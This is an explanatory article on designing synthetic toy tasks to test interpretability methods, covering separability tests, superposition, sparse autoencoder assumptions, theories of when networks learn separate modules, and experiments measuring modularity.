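# Choosing synthetic tasks that match the structure an interpretability method assumes

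## What a toy task is meant to prove about an interpretability method

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the results through a nonlinear function to the next layer. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The units that hold the intermediate results are called neurons, and their values on a particular input are the network's activations. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Nobody specifies the procedure the network learns, so it may differ from the one a person would have chosen. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) mention a small network that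 learned clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

Researchers have built many methods for recovering the procedures that networks use. Checking a method means comparing its answer with the right one, which nobody knows for a large network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) make this point in *INTERPBENCH* about circuits, the subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out particular behaviours. A good check has to tell true circuits from false ones, but no one knows the true circuits of the models people care about. Judging an answer by how plausible it seems is a poor substitute. In one case that Sharkey and colleagues cite, human annotators gave the same directions inside the language model BERT dramatically different meanings, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

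A toy task is an invented input-output problem, small enough that the experimenter knows its rule in full. A toy model is a small network trained on such a task or built for it by hand. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a paper on one family of interpretability methods, uses synthetic models because they are the only setting where anyone can compute how close a method came to the truth.

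### Three links

A test on a toy model is an inference with three links:

1. The task has a known structure.
2. Training puts that structure into the network.
3. The method recovers the structure from the network.

Task structure is how the task's rule splits into parts, if it does. Network structure is how the computation inside the trained network splits into parts, if it does, and these may differ from the task's parts. A module is a part of a network that does one job and that an experimenter can remove or study with little effect on the other jobs. Inferring that a network has two modules because its task consists of two unrelated sub-problems requires assuming that training produces those modules.

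This link is also the easiest to forget. The experimenter knows the task structure from the rule and can see the method's output. The network structure lies between them, and because the method is supposed to reveal that structure, the evidence for it has to come from a source other than the method.

A network can produce correct outputs without computing them in the way its designers planned. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes 3x + 2 and has three internal nodes, only one of which is supposed to do the computation. Even when a training technique forces that node to behave as planned and the network reaches perfect accuracy, the other two nodes can still affect the output. Anyone who scored a circuit-finding method against the plan would then wrongly penalize it for reporting those two nodes.

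### Sums, products and exclusive-or

Whether a rule splits into parts is partly a matter of arithmetic. A function is additively separable if it is a sum of terms, each depending on its own inputs only: f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). A function is multiplicative if one input scales the effect of another, as in a product or a logical AND. For two inputs that take the values 0 and 1, a four-point test separates the cases:

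f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The quantity is the difference between the effect of switching on a when b is on and the effect when b is off. For a sum g(a) + h(b), the two effects are equal and the quantity is 0, because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

| Rule | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
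| Product, a × b (same as AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, it equals a + b − 2ab, and the −2 in the table is the coefficient of the product ab. For any rule on two binary inputs, the four-point result is likewise the coefficient of ab after accounting for the separate contributions of a and b.

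When the inputs can take more than two values, the function is separable only if the result is 0 for every choice of two values of a and two of b. Whether it is separable also depends on the scale of the output, since taking logarithms turns a product of positive numbers into a sum.

A rule can fail the test for one pair of inputs and pass it for another. In x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the test gives 1 for x₁ and x₂ but 0 for x₁ and x₃, so the rule splits into two blocks, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, neither of which splits further. Whether this rule counts as decomposable depends on the kind of part one wants. A task is therefore non-decomposable for a given method if its rule does not split into independent parts of the kind that method can find.

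### Superposition

The best-known toy model shows that a task's rule does not by itself determine the structure of the network that learns it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each number stands for a feature, a property of the input that a larger network might represent. The number is zero with a fixed probability and is otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network computes h = Wx, where x is the list and W is a matrix of weights, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and b contains a constant for each feature. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space.

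Suppose a network has to represent five features in a layer with two dimensions. When the features are dense, meaning almost always nonzero, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When they are sparse, it keeps more than two by letting their directions overlap. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. If all five features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon.

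This works because of how the directions are spaced. Each lies 72° from two of the others and 144° from the remaining two. If a single feature is active, the read-outs for its neighbours pick up roughly 0.31 of its value (the cosine of 72°), and the read-outs for the far pair pick up roughly −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a slightly negative b reduces the positive ones. Two features active together cause problems, but when each is active 5% of the time, this happens on only about 2% of inputs. Without the ReLU, the arrangement has no benefit, and a purely linear network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions.

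Each output in this task copies one input, so the task splits into five independent parts however often the features occur. But the structure the network learns depends on the data as well as on this simple rule. When the experimenter changes only how often the features occur, the network goes from two clean directions to five overlapping ones.

Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data because nobody had a ground truth for features, and they said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out a narrower limit, which is that early toy models of superposition concern how a network represents features and involve largely trivial computation.

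### What four families of method assume

Every interpretability method assumes some structure, but papers seldom state it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. They chose the ten deliberately, so the count can't be generalized to the field. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely show whether a paper has one.

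A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It assumes that the activations really are such a sum, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) writes as x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, with far more directions f than dimensions and almost all the coefficients a equal to zero on any one input. This includes the premise that a concept is a direction, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) identifies as implicit in the approach. Some concepts don't fit this premise, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in two dimensions in some language models. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from earlier work.

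Parameter decomposition works on a network's weights instead of its activations. It assumes that the weights are a sum of components and that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and tried it on three toy models whose mechanisms they took as known. One was a model of "compressed computation", which has to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

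Circuit search assumes that a small set of parts carries out the behaviour and that an experimenter can measure each part's effect separately. The second assumption is a practical necessity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that nobody can try every possible circuit in a large network, so existing methods decide component by component.

Input attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output and assumes that these shares add up across inputs. In two standard versions, Shapley values and integrated gradients, the shares sum to the change in output from a baseline input.

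The four-point test applies to parts of a network as well as to inputs. If a and b record whether two parts are switched on, and either part alone is enough for the behaviour, the result is the OR row of the table. Switching off just one part changes nothing, so a search that scores parts singly would discard both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the known problems with causal methods: ablations, which delete a part to see what breaks, can leave behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways compensate.

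XOR is a problem for attribution. Moving from (0,0) to (1,1) leaves the output at 0, so the attributions for the two inputs must sum to 0. By symmetry each is 0, even though flipping either input alone would change the output.

### Reading a failure and reading a pass

If a parameter decomposition method returns an uninterpretable result on a network trained to multiply, the method may be bad, or the network may contain no sparsely used components for it to find. We need separate evidence about the network to know which.

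One solution is to generate activations directly instead of training a model to produce them. Korznikov and colleagues did this with sparse sums of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. This built in the structure that sparse autoencoders assume, so a failure would be due to the autoencoders. In the simpler setting, where every direction was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth recovered 99.9%, which shows that the directions were recoverable.

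When some directions were much rarer than others, the same three types recovered only 7–9% and the best recovered 43%. All of their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations (the explained variance). This is weaker evidence against the methods, since the rarest directions appeared only a few times in a million samples.

Tests that involve training don't have this protection. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes a suite of 61 models trained to show known quirks. Even when models showed the same quirk equally strongly, how well interpretability techniques could expose it depended on the training method and data. The models may have differed in internal structure, or only in how visible that structure was to the techniques. Either way, knowing how a model behaved was not enough to predict what a method would find in it.

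The same problem arises in work on input attribution, with simpler functions. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) uses functions with known feature importances as a test. It warns that the comparison can go wrong when the network fits the data imperfectly, or when there are so many inputs that models with different correct explanations fit equally well.

A matched task is a toy task that avoids the ambiguity because someone has shown, without using the method under test, that the trained network contains the structure the method assumes.

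A pass is also open to doubt, because a method may impose its own structure on any data. Hindupur and colleagues worked out what several types of sparse autoencoder assume about how concepts are arranged. Two common types can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the rest, and a third only if concepts differ in angle and each occupy the same number of dimensions. When the team built toy data that broke these conditions, the autoencoders missed the affected concepts. By the same reasoning, toy data that happen to meet the conditions will make the method look better than it is.

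A more drastic test is to give the method a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a dead fish that neuroscientists placed in a brain scanner in 2009. The scan appeared to show responses to human emotions because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper collects reports of attribution, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery producing plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. It also shows that a simple classifier trained on the activations of a randomised BERT could predict the sentiment of film-review sentences better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still preserved differences between the sentences.

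A method can also pass by luck, when many answers would pass and it happens to return one of them. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, small enough that they could list every circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A method that reported any one of these explanations would have passed the usual tests, even though most of them are incompatible with one another.

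The problem worsened as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000. But the choice of task could reduce the number of valid readings, which fell as the researchers trained one network on more logic gates at once, up to about four.

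## When mathematics says a task will produce separate modules

### Multiplying with squares

Take a network with one hidden layer whose units square what they receive. Each unit computes (ax + by + c)² for some weights a and b and some constant c, and the output is a weighted sum of the units. Two such units are enough to multiply:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Both units read both inputs, as any other pair would have to. If one unit read only x, the other would have to supply the whole xy term. It would therefore need to read y as well, and its square would contain a y² term that the first unit could not cancel.

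A third unit loosens the constraint:

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

Here two units depend on one input each, and only the unit that squares x + y depends on both. At least one unit must depend on both inputs, however many units the layer contains. Units that each depend on a single input add up to a function of x plus a function of y. The four-point test gives 0 for any such sum but 1 for a product. The same argument holds for ReLUs and any other nonlinearity, provided the network has one hidden layer and its output is a weighted sum.

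The function x² + y² needs no shared unit, since one unit can square x and another can square y. But two units that both read both inputs can compute it too:

x² + y² = ((x + y)/√2)² + ((x − y)/√2)²

Weight decay, the common training penalty on squared weights, doesn't favour either version, because the squared input weights sum to 2 in both and the output weights are all 1. So a separable rule allows separate modules but doesn't require them. A product requires some sharing within a single hidden layer, though the amount can vary.

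### Where the interaction falls

A deeper network can be almost entirely modular even when the rule it computes is multiplicative. Suppose the rule is g(x)·h(y), where x and y are images of handwritten digits and g and h map each image to its number. One group of units can compute g, another can compute h, and a few units at the end can multiply the results.

If x and y are positive, a network can instead take the logarithm of each input separately, add the results, and exponentiate the sum. This doesn't work for zero or negative numbers. A network could still handle the magnitudes of nonzero inputs with logarithms, but whether the product is negative depends on the exclusive-or of the two signs, which isn't separable.

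The modules a network learns also depend on the operations its architecture provides. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a curve for each connection and adds up the results at each node, so in its basic form it can't multiply directly. *KAN* (2024) describes one trained on xy. Pruning reduced its five hidden nodes to two, and the pruned network used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), in which each node combines both inputs. A network trained to divide positive numbers kept a single hidden node and computed x/y as the exponential of log x − log y. The follow-up paper, *KAN 2.0* (2024), added nodes that multiply. A network with these nodes, trained on xy, used one of them, and all the curves on its connections became straight lines.

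A multiplicative task can therefore still be modular. A product needs an interaction somewhere, but the architecture influences whether it happens in one node near the output or throughout a layer.

### Range and independence

When a separate solution and a mixed one both work, as with x² + y², something other than the rule determines which one the network learns. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly what that is for one simple kind of network.

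Their network is a linear autoencoder. It encodes a list of variables s, called sources, in the activities z of its neurons and then reads the sources back out perfectly:

z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0

There are more neurons than sources. The activities can't be negative, because biological neurons can't fire at a negative rate. The optimal code is the one with the lowest energy among those that satisfy these equations. Energy is the average of |z|² plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. In ordinary machine learning, ReLUs and weight decay are the nearest equivalents to the constraint on activities and the penalty on weights. A code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

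Whether a task produces separate modules depends on the energy needed to keep activities from going negative. Suppose the sources average zero and a mixed neuron computes w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. The constant b has to offset the most negative value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, and it adds b² to the average energy. Two separate neurons with constants b₁ and b₂ would add b₁² + b₂² instead. If both terms reach their lowest values on the same data point, then b = b₁ + b₂, and the mixed neuron uses more energy because (b₁ + b₂)² is larger than b₁² + b₂². If they never reach their lowest values together, b can be smaller and mixing may use less energy.

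The full condition also accounts for correlations. The best code is modular if, for every set of weights w that mixes sources,

(min w·s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

The first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different sources, and ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the average of their product. The condition assumes each source is centred on zero, with its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. If the inequality fails for even one choice of w, the best code is at least partly mixed. The value of λ makes no difference.

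Two small datasets illustrate this. In the first, the sources (s₁, s₂) lie at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), with probabilities that give them a correlation of c. In the second, they lie at the corners of a diamond, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with equal probability. A separate code uses the neurons s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. A mixed code uses (s₁ + s₂ + b)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂ + b)/√2, where b is 2 for the square and 1 for the diamond. Both codes have the same weight penalty, so the comparison between them depends only on their activity.

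| Data | Correlation | Activity cost, separate code | Activity cost, mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | any c between −1 and 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond | 0 | 3 | 2 |

For the square, the general inequality reduces to |w₁w₂| + c·w₁w₂ > 0, which holds for every mixed neuron unless the correlation c is exactly 1 or −1. The best code is therefore fully modular even at a correlation of 0.9. The diamond's sources are uncorrelated, but mixing them reduces the activity penalty by a third, because each source is zero whenever the other is at an extreme.

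Statistical independence is sufficient for modularity because independent sources produce every combination of their extreme values. Dorrell and colleagues prove that sources that aren't independent will also produce modules if the data include all of these combinations, however rare some of them are.

The diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees. The variables s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ each take the values 1 and −1, in all four combinations, and each neuron of the mixed code depends on only one of them. So the best code for the diamond is modular, but its modules correspond to different variables from the ones the experimenter chose. An interpretability method that correctly recovered these modules would seem to fail if someone scored it against s₁ and s₂.

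The condition can be very sensitive to individual data points. In one dataset, deleting a single point changed the best code from modular to mixed. This is partly because the condition requires perfect reconstruction. With some reconstruction error allowed, the best code ignored very improbable points. A toy dataset should therefore include the extreme combinations often enough to affect training.

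The same reasoning applies to linear recurrent networks, which update their activities step by step, when they have to generate two cosine waves. If one frequency is a whole multiple of the other, the best code mixes the waves. For example, cos t and cos 2t are never both −1, and their sum never falls below −1.125, so a neuron carrying both needs a constant of only 1.125 instead of 2. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values and the code is modular. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, the code should also be modular. Experiments support this, but the researchers have proved it only in limited settings.

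The exact condition applies to linear autoencoders with one-dimensional sources and a squared activity cost. For other activity costs and multidimensional sources, the team proved only that a full range is sufficient. None of these theorems covers a network that computes something from its sources, such as their product. The team's nonlinear networks followed the same general pattern. But when the team removed the energy and nonnegativity constraints, which it tried in one task, the hidden layer didn't separate the two variables even when they were independent.

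### Why a separable part may not get its own module

Even when part of a task is separable, a network may not learn a module for it, because the input may offer another way to get the same answer. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a family of artificial datasets. Each example has n features, each +1 or −1, plus a tag, which is an input switched on only for that example. The network has to copy some of the features and also output a tag. It can produce the feature outputs from the features or memorise them from the tags, but only the first method helps with new examples. The researchers call a network systematic if its feature outputs depend only on the features and its tag outputs only on the tags.

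They analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. For gradient descent from small random weights, exact formulas describe all of training. The network learns a set of modes, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and each mode grows along its own curve. In these datasets, the mode that produces the feature outputs also takes input from the name tags and contributes to the tag outputs, so an ordinary dense network never becomes systematic on any dataset in the family.

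"Never" is exact here, though the effect can be small. Suppose the network trains on N examples in which the features are balanced and uncorrelated, and each tag has strength r. In the solution with the smallest weights, which this kind of training approaches, a share N/(N + r²) of each feature output comes from the feature itself and the rest comes from the tag. With four training examples and r = 1, the feature supplies 80% of the output. A new example has a tag that never appeared in training, so its output is only 80% of what it should be. With a thousand training examples, the shortfall is about 0.1%.

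Dividing the network into modules helps only if the division is exactly right. When Jarvis and colleagues gave the feature outputs and the tag outputs separate hidden layers but connected both layers to the whole input, the tags still affected the feature outputs. The network became systematic only when one pathway received only features and the other only tags. Building this network requires knowing the structure in advance, so the result is little evidence of whether ordinary training would find that structure.

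The theorems cover only linear networks on this family of datasets. The team also trained nonlinear convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits, with one output for the separate digits and another for the whole number from 0 to 999. The digit output generalised well when it had its own layers but not when it shared layers with the whole-number output.

### Models that can only add

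The name tags weakened a solution that the network could still mostly learn. Some other models can fit the training data perfectly, but the way they learn rules out the correct solution. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) proved this in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* for kernel models, which keep their internal representation fixed and train only a weighted sum at the end. Very wide networks and networks with large initial weights behave approximately like kernel models.

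Their inputs consist of components, such as a shape and a colour. A representation is "compositionally structured" if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. On any input, a kernel model with such a representation adds up one value for each component, and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training. The authors call this conjunction-wise additivity. With two components, the model computes the following for a pair it has seen:

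f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term lets the model memorise any answer for a training pair. For a new pair that term is missing, so the output is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), whatever the true rule is.

Such a model can generalise on symbolic addition, where each component stands for a hidden number and the target is the sum of the two. The form of the model fits this rule, but its answers can still be too small because the memorised term fits part of each sum during training. In one example, the model trains on every pair of numbers from −4 to 4 that includes a 0, and each component accounts for 40% of the representation and the pair for 20%. Lippl and Stachenfeld's formula then predicts that the model's answers to new sums will be two thirds of the true value, so it will answer 4 for 3 + 3. Training on more rows and columns of the addition table reduces the error.

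Transitive equivalence is a task it can't generalise on. Here A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the model has to judge whether two items belong together. After learning that A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C. Suppose training leaves out the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC. The first two are matches and should score above some threshold, and the last two should score below it. But for an additive model

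f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

because both sides contain the same four terms. The scores on the left can't both be above the threshold while those on the right are both below it. This is the four-point test again, applied to a rule that is the opposite of exclusive-or. Ordering is different: a model can judge whether A ranks above C by subtracting one item's value from the other's, which is additive. A multiplication table fails for the same reason as equivalence. The model can memorise the entries it has seen but can't extend them to new pairs.

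The theorem concerns the function that the model computes, so a model can behave as though it had separate modules without containing any. In the random networks that the theory includes, each hidden unit takes input from all the components. The output for a new pair still splits into two contributions, but no group of units produces just one of them.

Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on image versions of the additive tasks also behaved roughly like additive models, and they underestimated new sums as the theory predicts. But the theory gives no quantitative bounds for these networks. It also doesn't cover networks whose internal features change substantially during training, such as those that learn clock arithmetic.

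### Several hidden processes in one sequence

Recent work tests whether transformers, the type of network behind language models, develop separate structure without anyone building it in. Transformers learn to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or some other symbol) in a sequence. The toy sequences in this work come from hidden processes, which typically move at random among a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. With three states, a belief has two free numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1.

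Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five three-state processes at once, each of which takes two numbers to track. They gave every combination of the five symbols its own token, 432 in all, so nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five processes. A network could track the joint belief over all 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, which takes 242 dimensions, or track the five beliefs separately, which takes 10.

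Their theorem shows that the separate version loses nothing under conditional independence, which means that, given the token, a predictor can update its belief about each process without using its beliefs about the others. A joint belief that starts as a product of separate beliefs then remains one, so the 10 numbers describing the separate beliefs determine all 242 in the joint belief. This is a case of g(x)·h(y) in which the product is computed last. A transformer's output layer makes that product easy to compute because it exponentiates its scores, so adding the scores from separate parts multiplies the corresponding probabilities.

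The theorem describes the data and the best possible predictor, so whether transformers use separate beliefs has to be tested by experiment. In a small transformer with 120-dimensional activations, 11 dimensions came to hold 95% of the variation, compared with 135 if it had tracked the joint belief. The result was similar with 480 dimensions, where the joint belief would have fitted easily. The parts of the activations that tracked the five processes were close to perpendicular. Simple recurrent networks also tended to use separate beliefs, though their dimension counts were less clear-cut at larger sizes.

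Shai and colleagues then broke the condition by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. An observer can't tell whether a token is real, and so informative about all five processes, or random, and so informative about none. The correct belief is now a mixture of two products, which in general isn't a product, so tracking the processes separately loses information. Even so, at every noise level the transformers' representations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed near that size throughout training, and with more noise they gradually expanded. A network can therefore have separate parts even when its task doesn't strictly divide into them, especially early in training.

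In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to processes, which they call agents, that take each other's output as input. If the beliefs about two agents start out uncorrelated, and the predictor sees everything both agents do, the joint belief remains a product. They also proved that any joint process of two sequences can be written as two agents in feedback, but this split is useful only when the agents are small enough to save dimensions.

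Representing beliefs separately can take far fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. In a version of the game of telephone where N agents pass symbols around a ring, the separate beliefs take 8N dimensions and the joint belief takes 9ᴺ − 1. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions compared with 59,048. For three to five agents, the dimension counts of trained transformers differed from 8N by at most one.

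A low dimension count is indirect evidence of modules, since Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that counts based on variation miss features in superposition. They therefore also intervened on a network modeling a system of two agents, overwriting the part of the activations that tracked one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implies. The intervention is better evidence of a module because it shows that one part can change while the other stays in place. However, some of the processes they tried didn't respond to such edits.

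Their last result is that the beliefs no longer stay separate when the sequence omits one agent's symbols. The predictor then has to average over everything that agent might have done, which makes the update a sum of products. In one system this raised the theoretical requirement from 8 dimensions to about 22. Trained transformers needed 16 dimensions on average with the full sequence and 27 with one agent hidden, and the count rose in all ten comparisons. The underlying process was the same in both conditions, so knowing that a toy dataset's generator has separate parts isn't enough to predict separate parts in the network.

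## Experiments that change the task and measure modularity

### Changing goals

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that simulated evolution produces modular networks when the goal keeps changing but its subgoals stay the same. One problem from this line of work uses an artificial retina with eight pixels. Each half of the retina has its own set of patterns that count as objects. In one environment the network has to detect whether both halves contain an object, and in another whether at least one does. Switching environments changes the last step from AND to OR but doesn't change the two recognition problems, so a network that solves them in separate places can adapt by changing a few connections near its output. Networks evolved in a constant environment weren't modular and adapted more slowly. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve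 exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail with other types of network. It also depends on how networks mutate. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply a connection by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. When the goals were modular, only the multiplying mutations led to modular structure. Multiplying a connection that is near zero leaves it near zero, so unused connections stay weak, whereas adding random numbers makes them drift away from zero.

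One forum user tested changing goals on image networks. The inputs were pairs of handwritten digits joined side by side, and the second-to-last layer had two units, enough to hold one number for each digit. Some networks were always trained to output x + y, the sum of the two digits. Others were trained to output ax + by, where a and b were random nonzero integers from −8 to 8 that changed every 10 passes through the data. Training lasted 100 passes, and a and b were both 1 for the last 10, so all the networks finished on the same task.

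To measure overlap, the user kept one digit fixed, replaced the other with a random image, and calculated how far the activations moved:

|v − w| / √(|v||w|)

Here v and w are the activations for the two inputs. In a modular network, the units that handle the unchanged digit shouldn't respond to the change, which lowers the score. The average score was about 0.68 for the fixed sum (±0.02 over four runs) and about 0.55 for changing coefficients (±0.05 over roughly four runs). Once or twice, training with changing coefficients failed completely.

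The user thought that changing the goals had some effect but wasn't satisfied with the measure, and said that the difficulty of measuring actual modularity held the experiment back. One problem with the measure is that a perfectly modular network doesn't always get the same score. Half of such a network still responds to the new digit, and the size of the response depends on how differently that half represents the two images.

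The two tasks also require different information. A network trained only on x + y can keep just the sum of the digits. When the coefficients change, the two-unit layer has to preserve both digits, but it could do this by encoding either x and y or x + y and x − y. So the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that each digit got its own unit.

### Connection costs

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal constant and penalized connections instead. Their networks evolved for 25,000 generations to detect whether both halves of the retina contained an object. In one condition, selection depended on accuracy alone. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, although this penalty affected selection only a quarter of the time.

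Clune and his co-authors measured modularity with Q, a standard score for any network. An algorithm divides the network into groups, then compares the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected in a random network. Q doesn't measure what the groups do, so they also checked whether the left and right inputs fell into different groups.

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
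|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a node that perfectly answers each half | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to switch from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |

Both conditions used the same task, so the cost caused the difference. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity and found perfect solutions throughout the range. Selecting for accuracy alone therefore didn't favour modular networks.

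They then tested the connection cost on a task they considered non-modular, deciding whether any four pixels were on. Q was again higher with the cost than without it, though lower than on the retina task. A connection cost can therefore raise Q even when the task doesn't divide obviously into parts, so a high Q is weak evidence that a network's structure matches its task's.

The pixel-counting task isn't a perfect negative control. It was called non-modular because it needs information from all eight pixels, but so does detecting objects on both sides. A network could count the pixels in each half separately and then add the counts. Each half would have to pass on a count, whereas in the object-detection task it only has to pass on a yes or no.

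The results were clearer on a task made of five separate exclusive-or problems. Networks formed separate modules for these problems in nearly every trial with the connection penalty, and almost never without it. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) similarly reports that networks evolved on tasks with nested structure became hierarchical only when connections were penalized.

A penalty can also change what a network computes. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a connection cost to networks trained on navigation tasks with reinforcement learning. Separate modules for movement along the X and Y axes emerged consistently in two of the environments. As the cost increased further, the networks relied more on information about the goal until they used nothing else, and past a certain point their performance collapsed.

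### Weight masks and the question of reuse

To find out whether ordinary training produces modular networks without a connection cost, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks normally and froze their weights. They then trained a mask to delete as many weights as possible while the network could still perform one subtask. They wanted to know whether networks use different weights for different operations, and whether they reuse the same weights to perform one operation on two sets of inputs.

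For the first question, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to select the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

They also kept only the weights for one operation and tested the network on the other. Feedforward networks tended to perform the operation whose weights remained. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that the two operations were more intertwined in LSTMs.

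For the second question, networks had to compute a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each sum. A feedforward network can't use the same weights for both sums at once, so the experimenters gave it one pair at a time. Keeping only the weights for a + b left its accuracy at 100% on that sum and 1% on c + d, which is chance. Deleting those weights left 20% on a + b and 94% on c + d. LSTMs could have computed the sums one after the other with the same weights, but they separated them even more clearly, with the same deletion leaving 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d. Both types of network had learned addition separately for each pair.

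Csordás and colleagues consider this a failure, because a network that reused its adder would learn from more data and generalise better. But the result could be useful to someone who needs a toy model with two separable parts, since each sum mostly uses its own weights.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used a similar method and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four images. Three images followed a rule that combined two simpler rules with an AND, such as "one shape is inside the other" and "the shapes touch", and the fourth broke the combined rule. After training, the team looked for a small subnetwork that could apply one of the simpler rules. If the network was modular, this subnetwork would do better on examples that depended on its rule than on examples that depended on the other, and the network would do worse on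 the first kind than on the second once the subnetwork was removed.

One study tested two convolutional networks and a vision transformer on images, and a small version of BERT on grammatical agreement. Many of the models had separable subnetworks for the simpler rules that made up their task, though most didn't divide the task perfectly. In the language models, pretraining made this structure more consistent. These results are further evidence that a multiplicative task can still produce fairly separate parts.

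The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lepori and colleagues say their test resembles the earlier test of whether different operations use different weights, and both teams found at least partial separation. The earlier paper's negative result concerned reuse, which the odd-one-out tasks can't test because they never require the same operation on two separate sets of inputs.

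The tasks also differ in how their parts are connected. The two sums have no input or output units in common, and Csordás and his co-authors concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. "Inside" and "contact" are properties of the same image and contribute to the same answer.

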